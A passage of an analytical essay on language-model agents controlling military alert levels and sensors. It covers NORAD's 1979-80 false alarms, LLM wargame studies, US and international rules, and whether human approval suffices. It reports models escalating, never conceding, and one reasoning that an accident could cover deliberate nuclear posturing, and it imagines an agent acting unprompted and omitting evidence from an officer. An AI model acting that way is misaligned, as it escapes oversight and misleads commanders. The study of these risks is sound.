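Missing fewer attacks would barely make the alarm more reliable. Even if it never missed one, only about 1% of its alerts would be correct, because nearly all of its errors are false alerts on days without an attack. Adding a second sensor with the same error rates helps a great deal if the two sensors' errors are independent. Requiring both to agree makes about half of the alerts correct and cuts false alerts to about one every 27 years, but the pair would miss about 2% of real attacks instead of 1%.

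How likely an alarm is to be right depends on the political situation as well as the equipment. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100 on any day, the original single alarm would be right half the time. Officers would be correct to take it more seriously, but false alarms would be just as frequent as before, and they would come when people were most ready to believe them.

An alarm that is usually wrong may still justify a precaution. With these figures there are about 101 false alarms for each real one, so raising posture is worthwhile if its benefit in a real attack is more than 101 times the harm it does in a false alert. Waking bomber crews might easily meet that condition. The calculation changes if a false alert can itself cause an attack. If each false alert had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the alerts would provoke about one attack for every ten that would have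 happened anyway. At 1 in 100, they would provoke about as many attacks as they guarded against.

### Two agents responding to each other

Suppose two rival states each have an agent that sets alert levels from 1 to 5. The agents take turns, with two minutes between moves, and each goes one level above the level it observes on the other side. Both start at level 1. Side A then has a false alarm, and an officer begins a ten-minute review.

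| Minute | Event | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False alarm; A's agent goes up one level | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | B's agent observes level 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | A's agent observes level 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | B's agent observes level 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | A's agent observes level 5 and joins it there | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | The officer finds that the alarm was false | 5 | 5 |

One false alarm has taken side B from level 1 to level 5 by the fourth move, at minute 6. Side A reaches level 5 two minutes later, before the review ends. The officer's finding is correct but no longer much use, because side B is now at its highest alert and side A has a real reason to stay at its own. To bring the levels down, one side would have to persuade the other that the sequence began with an error.

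The climb depends on the rule that each agent must exceed what it observes. If each only matched the other, both would stop at level 2. The climb also depends on how quickly the agents move. With ten minutes between moves, the review would finish as side B was making its first response.

The model leaves out most of what happens in a real confrontation. Ships take time to move, and opponents cannot see each other's exact alert levels. Officers may intervene, telephone their counterparts or decide to wait, and a sensible designer would include a way to lower the alert level. All of this would slow or stop the escalation. Other omissions make the model too optimistic. For example, a worried observer might mistake level 2 for level 4. The model also starts with a single false alarm, but if both states had the daily alarm described above, they would set off this sequence about seven times a year.

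CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that some analysts fear "flash wars". The toy model shows how one could begin, but not how likely one is. The Cold War provides better evidence of what happens when a false alarm reaches armed forces on alert.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, collected warnings from satellites and radars and passed them to other command posts. False signals were routine. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, about one every four days, at which officers evaluated detections that might threaten North America. In the same 18 months, officers convened four "threat assessment conferences", which brought in more senior people. One of these concerned real missiles that Soviet forces had launched in training, and none concerned an attack.

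On 9 November 1979, warning displays showed a massive Soviet strike. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that test data had accidentally entered the live warning computers. Newspapers blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and says that software simulating an attack was running as a test and moved to the live displays in a way NORAD could not reproduce. NORAD had earlier requested a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds.

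In response to the false data, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and six minutes later satellites failed to confirm any attack. Accounts differ on what NORAD believed. Its briefers told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the outset. The National Security Archive says in a separate posting that eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way.

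The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. The count soon jumped to 200. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown wrote in *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, that bomber crews had orders to start their engines in less than two minutes. Six minutes after the first warning, the display showed 2,020 missiles.

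Hart and Goldwater list three reasons people soon doubted the data: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers on the displays did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The command posts could make these comparisons because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. The faulty chip was downstream of the sensors, so more sensors would not have helped anyone who saw only the processed message.

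The bombers went on alert despite these doubts. The duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of an attack, so although there was a human in the loop, he had little to decide. An officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Pacific Command responded to the conference, as its procedures required, by launching its airborne command post. According to the National Security Archive, the plane took off after officers had established that the warning was false, then stayed up for several hours.

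The alert lasted 33 minutes. Engineers added software to catch the error. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the software failed to catch the error. The crews started their engines again, and this alert lasted 17 minutes. Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's message with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines, and the Air Force set up a separate testing facility for $16 million.

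One of these alarms reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, recounted that a military assistant woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits a call at three in the morning.

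Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data and prevented anything irrevocable. They were less sure that the same people could have recognised a real attack if erroneous data had come first. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

The political scientist Scott Sagan is more critical, arguing that similar errors could have had worse results during a political crisis or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. After the 1979 incident, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and American officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might raise their own, starting a chain reaction. A US defence official could only say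 that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### Wargames and simulated crises

No comparable record exists for AI agents, so researchers have used games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the research organisation RAND, is an exploratory study built around a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also signalled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. Outside a game, this signal would work only if the opponent could detect the change and understand its meaning. RAND also suggests that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A single wargame can show how something might go wrong, but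 it can't establish how often that would happen.

Researchers began testing language models a few years later. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models act for invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Those models are now several generations old, so the study matters mainly for the research that followed. A group led by Max Lamparth compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'.

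Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, over 329 turns in total. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. On each turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

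The rules probably contributed to these results. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would usually lose territory, so refusing to concede may have been sensible play. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding.

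Two other results bear more directly on automatic posture changes. The first concerns accidents, in which the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had taken the action learned that this was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. In one case, a model reasoned that its own accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. A commander would not want an agent that had just raised an alert by mistake to reason this way.

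The second concerns time. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four it played against the other models. Their predictions of its restraint encouraged them to escalate, which supports the argument that a force must be seen as willing to respond. Under a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 to 900, and it won six of eight games. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised a lesser choice to the top of the scale. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

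A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), followed in August 2026. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

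These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's much higher ones, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which an event happened at least once. A model with a 10% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn would choose one at least once in about 79% of 15-turn games, if the turns were independent. The benchmark therefore does not replicate Payne's games, and its lower rates do not refute Payne's results.

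The paper's most useful finding for posture decisions is that all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows varied answers, so the test itself may account for some of the disagreement. Even so, an opponent would have trouble learning what an agent's behaviour means if the agent responded differently to the same event.

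### What the games say about fielded agents

These models chose among national policies, and none could switch on a radar or send a crew to its stations. Most nuclear-armed states have also said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The rates of nuclear use in the games are therefore a poor guide to what a deployed agent might do.

Inconsistency and sensitivity to deadlines are more likely to matter outside the games, because an agent choosing alert levels would also face repeated, ambiguous events under time pressure. An agent that seems restrained in an unhurried trial might behave differently when told that a missile could arrive in four minutes. Payne's games also produced no concessions, so it is unclear whether an agent that can raise an alert would lower it again without being told to.

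A cautious language model would not by itself remove the danger of escalation. The agents in the toy model did no strategic reasoning, and the officer who sent the bomber crews to their aircraft in June 1980 was following an instruction. A standing order to raise readiness on any warning could lead an agent to escalate even if it reasoned carefully about everything else.

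## Finding what law and policy require of a human

Most rules on military AI focus on the moment when a weapon selects a target and attacks it. The agent on the disputed coast moved a drone, switched on a radar and sent a ship's crew to their stations, but it did not select or attack a target. Whether any rule required a person's involvement depends on what the rule covers besides the attack itself. Suppose the force is American, since the United States has published unusually detailed rules.

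### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It governs the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, even autonomous ones, or to systems that are not weapon systems.

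The surveillance drone is unarmed, so the directive does not cover it. The directive probably does not cover the agent or the second radar either, but that depends on what counts as a weapon system. The directive takes its definition from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, and that definition includes a weapon's related equipment. If the second radar guides missiles for a coastal battery, it is arguably part of a weapon system, and perhaps the software that switches it on is too.

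Even then, the requirement for human judgement would have little effect, because it concerns the use of force and nobody has used any. Other requirements would matter more, and three lines in a log would not meet them. The system would have to go through realistic testing, show trained operators clearly which actions it will perform, and give them a clear procedure for switching functions off.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a system still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular flotilla rather than a type of ship. Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, so an agent that picks out a contact for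 a drone to inspect has not selected a target.

Under the directive, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its software tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to operators, prioritises the targets already selected and times the shot, as long as an operator keeps control over the selection. This wording assumes that the software brings things to a person's attention. The coastal agent instead cued another sensor and prioritised a contact that nobody had selected. The directive neither forbids these acts nor has a category for them.

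Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* are policies on weapons. The 2012 version was about functions in weapon systems, "including manned and unmanned platforms", while the 2023 version refers to armed platforms instead. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this a slight change in his annotated comparison for CNAS (2023).

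### Senior review and its exceptions

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they verify that the system will complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or ask an operator for more input. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the operating environment can require a new review.

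Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that engage only materiel, such as incoming missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again engaging only materiel
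- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel

The exemptions cover only the senior review. The requirements for testing and human judgement still apply, and the operators of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

The exemption for crewed platforms could matter a great deal when an agent controls defensive posture. Suppose that raising the warship's readiness one more level also puts its close-in gun into automatic mode. The gun needs no senior review because it defends a crewed ship under an operator's supervision, and the agent needs none if it is not a weapon system. Once an engineer connects the two, software decides when an autonomous weapon becomes active, yet the combination might still be exempt if an operator could stop the gun in time. The directive places its duty of care on the people who authorise,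 direct or operate a weapon, and its drafters seem to have assumed that one of them would also activate it.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, summarises a provision that requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must include the rationale, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

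### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and called for a review every year. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to work from, although the department could have replaced it without making the new version public. The defence committees should know if it has, because a separate law requires the Secretary to notify them of any change to the directive within 30 days.

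The order revived an argument about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the larger change of treating the kill chain that software runs as a weapon system in its own right. An agent that finds and ranks targets would then face the directive's requirements even if a separate weapon did the firing. A sensor agent might still fall outside them if nobody intended an attack when it moved the drone. The proposal also has a practical drawback, because suppliers replace language models often, and each substantial change could send the whole chain back to three senior officials.

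Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise. A Defense Department official has since described it as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official says that, according to the directive, the military has always kept a human operator in the loop for autonomous capabilities. But the directive permits weapons that engage targets without further human intervention, subject to review. The official also promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but the department would have to specify whether these include turning on a radar.

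US targeting doctrine, by contrast, is moving toward a larger role for AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes an unreleased revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. Humans initiate actions in current systems, but a new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says the speed of warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. It describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular system, but an agent that moves a drone unprompted is already initiating actions.

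### American rules for AI that is not a weapon

One requirement in NSPM-11 does apply to the coastal agent. National security agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", so an agency could meet this requirement by correcting the agent after it has acted. That would often be enough for the drone, but not for the radar. There may be other rules that are not public, since the memorandum also calls for a classified annex and a separate governance policy for AI in national security systems.

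The Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, from a 2021 memo, also extend beyond weapons and call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, some of which process surveillance. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. GAO's review director also said that the tenets are in a memo, which has less force than a department instruction.

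The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called for an "AI-first" force and set up a body that can waive internal requirements not imposed by statute. It did not add a general duty of human approval. The waiver power matters because Directive 3000.09 and the tenets are both internal policy. A limit on an agent is harder to remove if Congress has written it into law.

A memorandum on counter-drone equipment that Hegseth signed in September makes it matter more whether a system counts as a weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. The lighter review is reasonable for a camera or microphone, which emits nothing and harms nobody, but it would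 be less reasonable for software that controls a hundred of them and determines which areas go unwatched.

Congress has mostly asked for information. Besides the notices about waivers and changes to the directive, it requires an annual report until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Neither proposal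 would have required the coastal agent to seek human approval before it acted.

### The dispute over a supplier's limits

A supplier can also try to limit how a military uses its model. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the military from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. According to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

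The government can reasonably argue that commanders, unlike a software company, answer to elected leaders. The company can reply that the law has gaps, and that the people who build a model may be the first to learn where it is unreliable. Trump took the government's side in NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on. A supplier that discovered its model was misreading radar contacts would have to persuade the government to act.

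Neither side's terms would have done much to restrict the coastal agent. Anthropic's proposed limit covered fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI reportedly agreed that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control was required. That condition applies only if some other rule requires human control, and such a rule is hard to find for an agent that moves sensors.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

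International negotiators have also concentrated on weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2016, a group of governmental experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the treaty, and it has recently worked from a draft by its chair, called the "rolling text". In March 2026, the draft described such a weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The coastal agent doesn't meet this description because it did not engage a target. If it could put the ship's gun into automatic mode, a diplomat could argue that the agent and the gun together were a functionally integrated combination.

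At the March talks, the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care", which other delegations thought too weak. The experts eventually agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) adds that the experts have two years to develop it and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu,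 the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as sponsors of a proposal for formal negotiations, and the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Russia also drew out the talks, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites The Guardian. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

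China has taken a position between these camps. It has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them narrowly, as lethal systems that work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once they start, strike indiscriminately and keep changing by learning on their own. A weapon must meet all of these criteria, so one that a person could stop would fall outside the definition.

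The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to protect victims of war, wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. After the conference it urged governments to act on an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. The opponents include countries with some of the most advanced militaries, and a treaty without them would leave their weapons unregulated. A ban on unpredictable weapons might also create difficulties for a weapon controlled by a language-model agent, because the agent's responses can vary. Even the Red Cross's proposal addresses weapons rather than the retasking of sensors or changes in defensive posture.

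### Declarations on other military AI

Some international texts cover agents that don't fire weapons, but none is binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The declaration covers military AI capabilities in general. Endorsing states should give each capability a well-defined use, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An agent that can put a warship on alert is plausibly a high-consequence application. A state could still follow the declaration in full and let such an agent act without human approval, if senior officials oversaw the programme and somebody could switch it off.

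The REAIM summits, intergovernmental meetings on responsible military AI, have produced similar texts. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and calling for clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. The United States and China did not sign.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those areas include sensor management and defensive posture. The resolution does not specify which decisions a person must make.

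### Law that applies without a new treaty

Existing law does not depend on whether anyone calls the agent a weapon. On the night of the radar contact the two countries are at peace, so the law of armed conflict does not yet govern what the agent does. The UN Charter does apply, and it prohibits the threat or use of force against another state while preserving the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Raising a ship's readiness in home waters is very unlikely to count as an unlawful threat. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that even American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua did not, in the circumstances, breach this prohibition.

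Self-defence would become relevant if the ship were about to fire. A defensive response must be necessary and proportionate, and the United States and many other countries accept that a state may respond before an imminent attack begins. A faint radar contact would not justify firing. The law does not specify who must make this judgement, or how many times a sensor should look first, but the state remains responsible if its forces fire because of a mistaken confirmation.

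The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea advises commanders to avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars at ships they meet. Twenty-one navies in the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, including those of the United States and China, adopted it in 2014. The code is voluntary and was not drafted with AI agents in mind. If the coastal agent's second radar is a search radar, its transmission raises no issue under the code, but aiming a fire-control radar at a passing foreign ship would. An agent might see the two radars as interchangeable ways to get a better picture.

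If fighting breaks out between the two states, humanitarian law applies to both. As Anews explains, each side must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. It also requires constant care to spare civilians during "military operations", a term that covers more than attacks. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

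An agent that allocates sensors affects what verification is feasible. Suppose an officer is deciding whether to attack a vessel that may be a fishing boat, and the only drone able to identify it is ten minutes away because the agent sent it to another contact. If waiting is too dangerous, the officer may lawfully decide without the drone, even though the agent's earlier choice limited how well she could verify the target. The duty of constant care offers a basis for examining that choice too, at least for states that have accepted it in this form.

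Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A state could read "means or method" to include an agent that determines how its forces find targets, or it could treat that agent as ordinary equipment and skip the review. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but it is similarly unclear whether software outside that category needs review.

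### Commitments on nuclear weapons

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly covers the satellites, radars and software that a president relies on to know whether missiles are coming. The United States and China agreed on something narrower in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could produce the warning a president relied on without breaking that commitment, as long as the president made the decision.

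The broader version has since lost some support in American policy. Guidance accompanying a 2024 memorandum from Biden prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. In NSPM-11, Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the prohibition. Congress had adopted a policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action in executing the president's decisions, but the policy does not mention informing those decisions, the stage at which the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 arose.

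Both versions may fail to cover alert levels. When the duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines in June 1980, he was neither deciding to use nuclear weapons nor carrying out such a decision. An agent could give the same order today, and its operator could argue that the order broke no commitment, even though the other side might see the running engines as preparation for an attack.

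### The coastal sequence under these rules

The table follows the story's original sequence, then adds three rows at the end to show where the other rules would begin to apply.

| Step | What begins to apply | What it requires of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers connect the agent to the drone, the radars and the ship | NSPM-11's controllability requirement and the responsible AI tenets; the Political Declaration; possibly legal review | Test, oversee and be able to correct the agent |
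| The drone leaves the shipping lane | Nothing new | No approval |
| The second radar transmits | The code for encounters at sea, if this is a fire-control radar aimed at a ship | Avoid simulating an attack |
| The warship's readiness goes up | The Charter's ban on threats, in an extreme case | No approval |
| A higher alert level puts the ship's gun into automatic mode | Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate judgement over the use of force, and supervision of the gun; perhaps no senior review |
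| The gun fires at the contact | The law of self-defence and, if fighting begins between the states, humanitarian law | Fire only if necessary and proportionate; take feasible precautions |
| The agent moves the drone again during the fighting | The duty of constant care, for states bound by it | Take care to spare civilians, including when allocating sensors |

The agent moves the drone both before and during the fighting, and the software may treat the two moves identically. They are legally different, because the outbreak of fighting brings civilians on the ferries under rules that did not apply before. Somebody has to tell the agent that fighting has begun, or take control of the drone.

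Before the fighting, the clearest limit on any of the agent's three acts was the commander's order to keep the second radar silent. The order bound her subordinates, but no treaty or directive required her to give it. She had given no such order about the ship's readiness.

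## Deciding whether a human decision at the end of the chain is enough

After the night of the faint contact, the commander could fill the gap in her orders by requiring the agent to ask the watch officer before it changes the ship's readiness. Suppose a similar contact appears a week later. The agent sends the officer a request containing a radar track heading for the port, a drone image that may show a hull, and a recommendation to raise the alert. The request leaves out a signal that a fishing boat's transponder sent from the same spot 20 minutes earlier. The officer reads the request carefully and approves it. A person has made a reasonable final decision, but the crew has still gone to its stations because of a fishing boat.

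Davidovic argues that a human decision at the end of the chain lacks the human judgement that policymakers want. Her argument is about lethal operations, and she accepts that some other uses of agents may be compatible with human control. If she is right, though, an approval step may do little more than attribute the agent's work to a person.

### The argument

Davidovic starts with four features that make language-model agents attractive to militaries and claims that each moves authority from people to software. She means two kinds of authority: the right and power to make choices that matter morally or legally, and the right and obligation to form the beliefs behind those choices.

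The first feature is initiative, which includes deciding when the evidence is good enough and when to ask a person. Even if a programmer writes a rule about when to ask, a language model may have to interpret it. The second is interpretation. An agent might have to reconcile a drone feed showing four vehicles with a patrol's report of a "small convoy", and its reasons for choosing one reading over another are hard to inspect.

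The third is goal-setting, because an agent that breaks an order into sub-goals also reinterprets what the commander wanted. The last is memory. An agent that remembers that tree shade changed the colour of an enemy vehicle may accept a less certain identification next time. An observer who sees it treat two similar situations differently can't easily tell whether it was using something it remembered or made a mistake.

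From there the argument runs as follows:

1. When an agent gathers and combines battlefield data, these features let it decide what to look for, what the results mean and when it has enough.
2. What the agent includes and omits largely explains why a force strikes one target and not another.
3. Human judgement counts only if people can point to it as a key part of the explanation and justification for the outcome.
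4. A person who decides on the basis of the agent's selection does not supply that part.
5. The person's decision therefore falls short of the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons.

The conclusion goes beyond the wording of most rules, under which an officer who approves a strike has exercised judgement over the use of force. Davidovic argues that the approval no longer serves its intended purpose.

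### Three objections

One objection is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic agrees that nobody has to decide at every step, but she thinks an agent that sets its own sub-goals and revises its plans takes the outcome too far from anything its developers or commander intended. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a general certificate of reliability, since a tester who passed the coastal agent decided nothing about the second radar. The reply is weaker when someone has made a specific decision that the agent cannot reinterpret. If an engineer had disconnected the radar on the commander's order, the commander's judgement would explain why it stayed off, however long ago she gave the order. Davidovic allows for such decisions by recommending that developers build parts of the agent's control loop that no language model interprets.

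People might also supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this objection seriously but says that nobody could keep up with so much data and so many small choices. The supervisor would need another AI system to check the first, and that system would make its own interpretations. The supervisor would also be judging whether the software was performing as expected, not whether a contact is hostile. This reply is convincing for satellites that receive a hundred new instructions a minute, but less so for a radar that the agent switches on twice a night, because an officer usually has time to think about that. Whether live supervision is possible depends on how often the agent does something important, which varies between tools.

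The officer who stops to think still relies on what the agent has supplied. Davidovic uses a comparison to answer the third objection, that a final human decision is enough. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene of a murder and that the accused has the same type of gun as the murder weapon, but does not mention that video supports the accused's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. Anyone asking why would look mainly at what the police officer left out, not at the prosecutor's signature on the charging papers.

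The comparison works for that case but may not for others. One way to find out whose judgement explains a decision is to change one contribution at a time. Suppose nine of ten officers approve the alert when the agent's request omits the transponder signal, but only one of the same ten approves when the request includes it. Replacing one officer with another would change the answer about one time in five, while switching the version of the request would change it for at least eight of the ten officers. With these invented figures, the agent's selection explains far more than the officer does. But if the same five officers approved either way, the difference would come from the officers, and the missing signal would explain nothing.

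Davidovic's standard varies. She first asks that human judgement be a key part of the explanation, but in answering the third objection she asks only that it be a part. An officer who might well have refused meets the weaker standard. The stronger one rules out the officer with the incomplete file, but may also rule out many commanders who rely on human staff. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief by Ingvild Bode, describes agency as distributed between people and machines along a spectrum, which fits the ten officers better than a pass-or-fail test of each decision.

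The law partly remedies the prosecutor's problem. In Kyles v. Whitley (1995), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors have a duty to learn of evidence favourable to the accused that the police hold. A watch officer could have a similar duty to ask what the agent omitted, and would need a record of the sensor reports that did not come through the agent to do so.

### Human staffs also choose what commanders see

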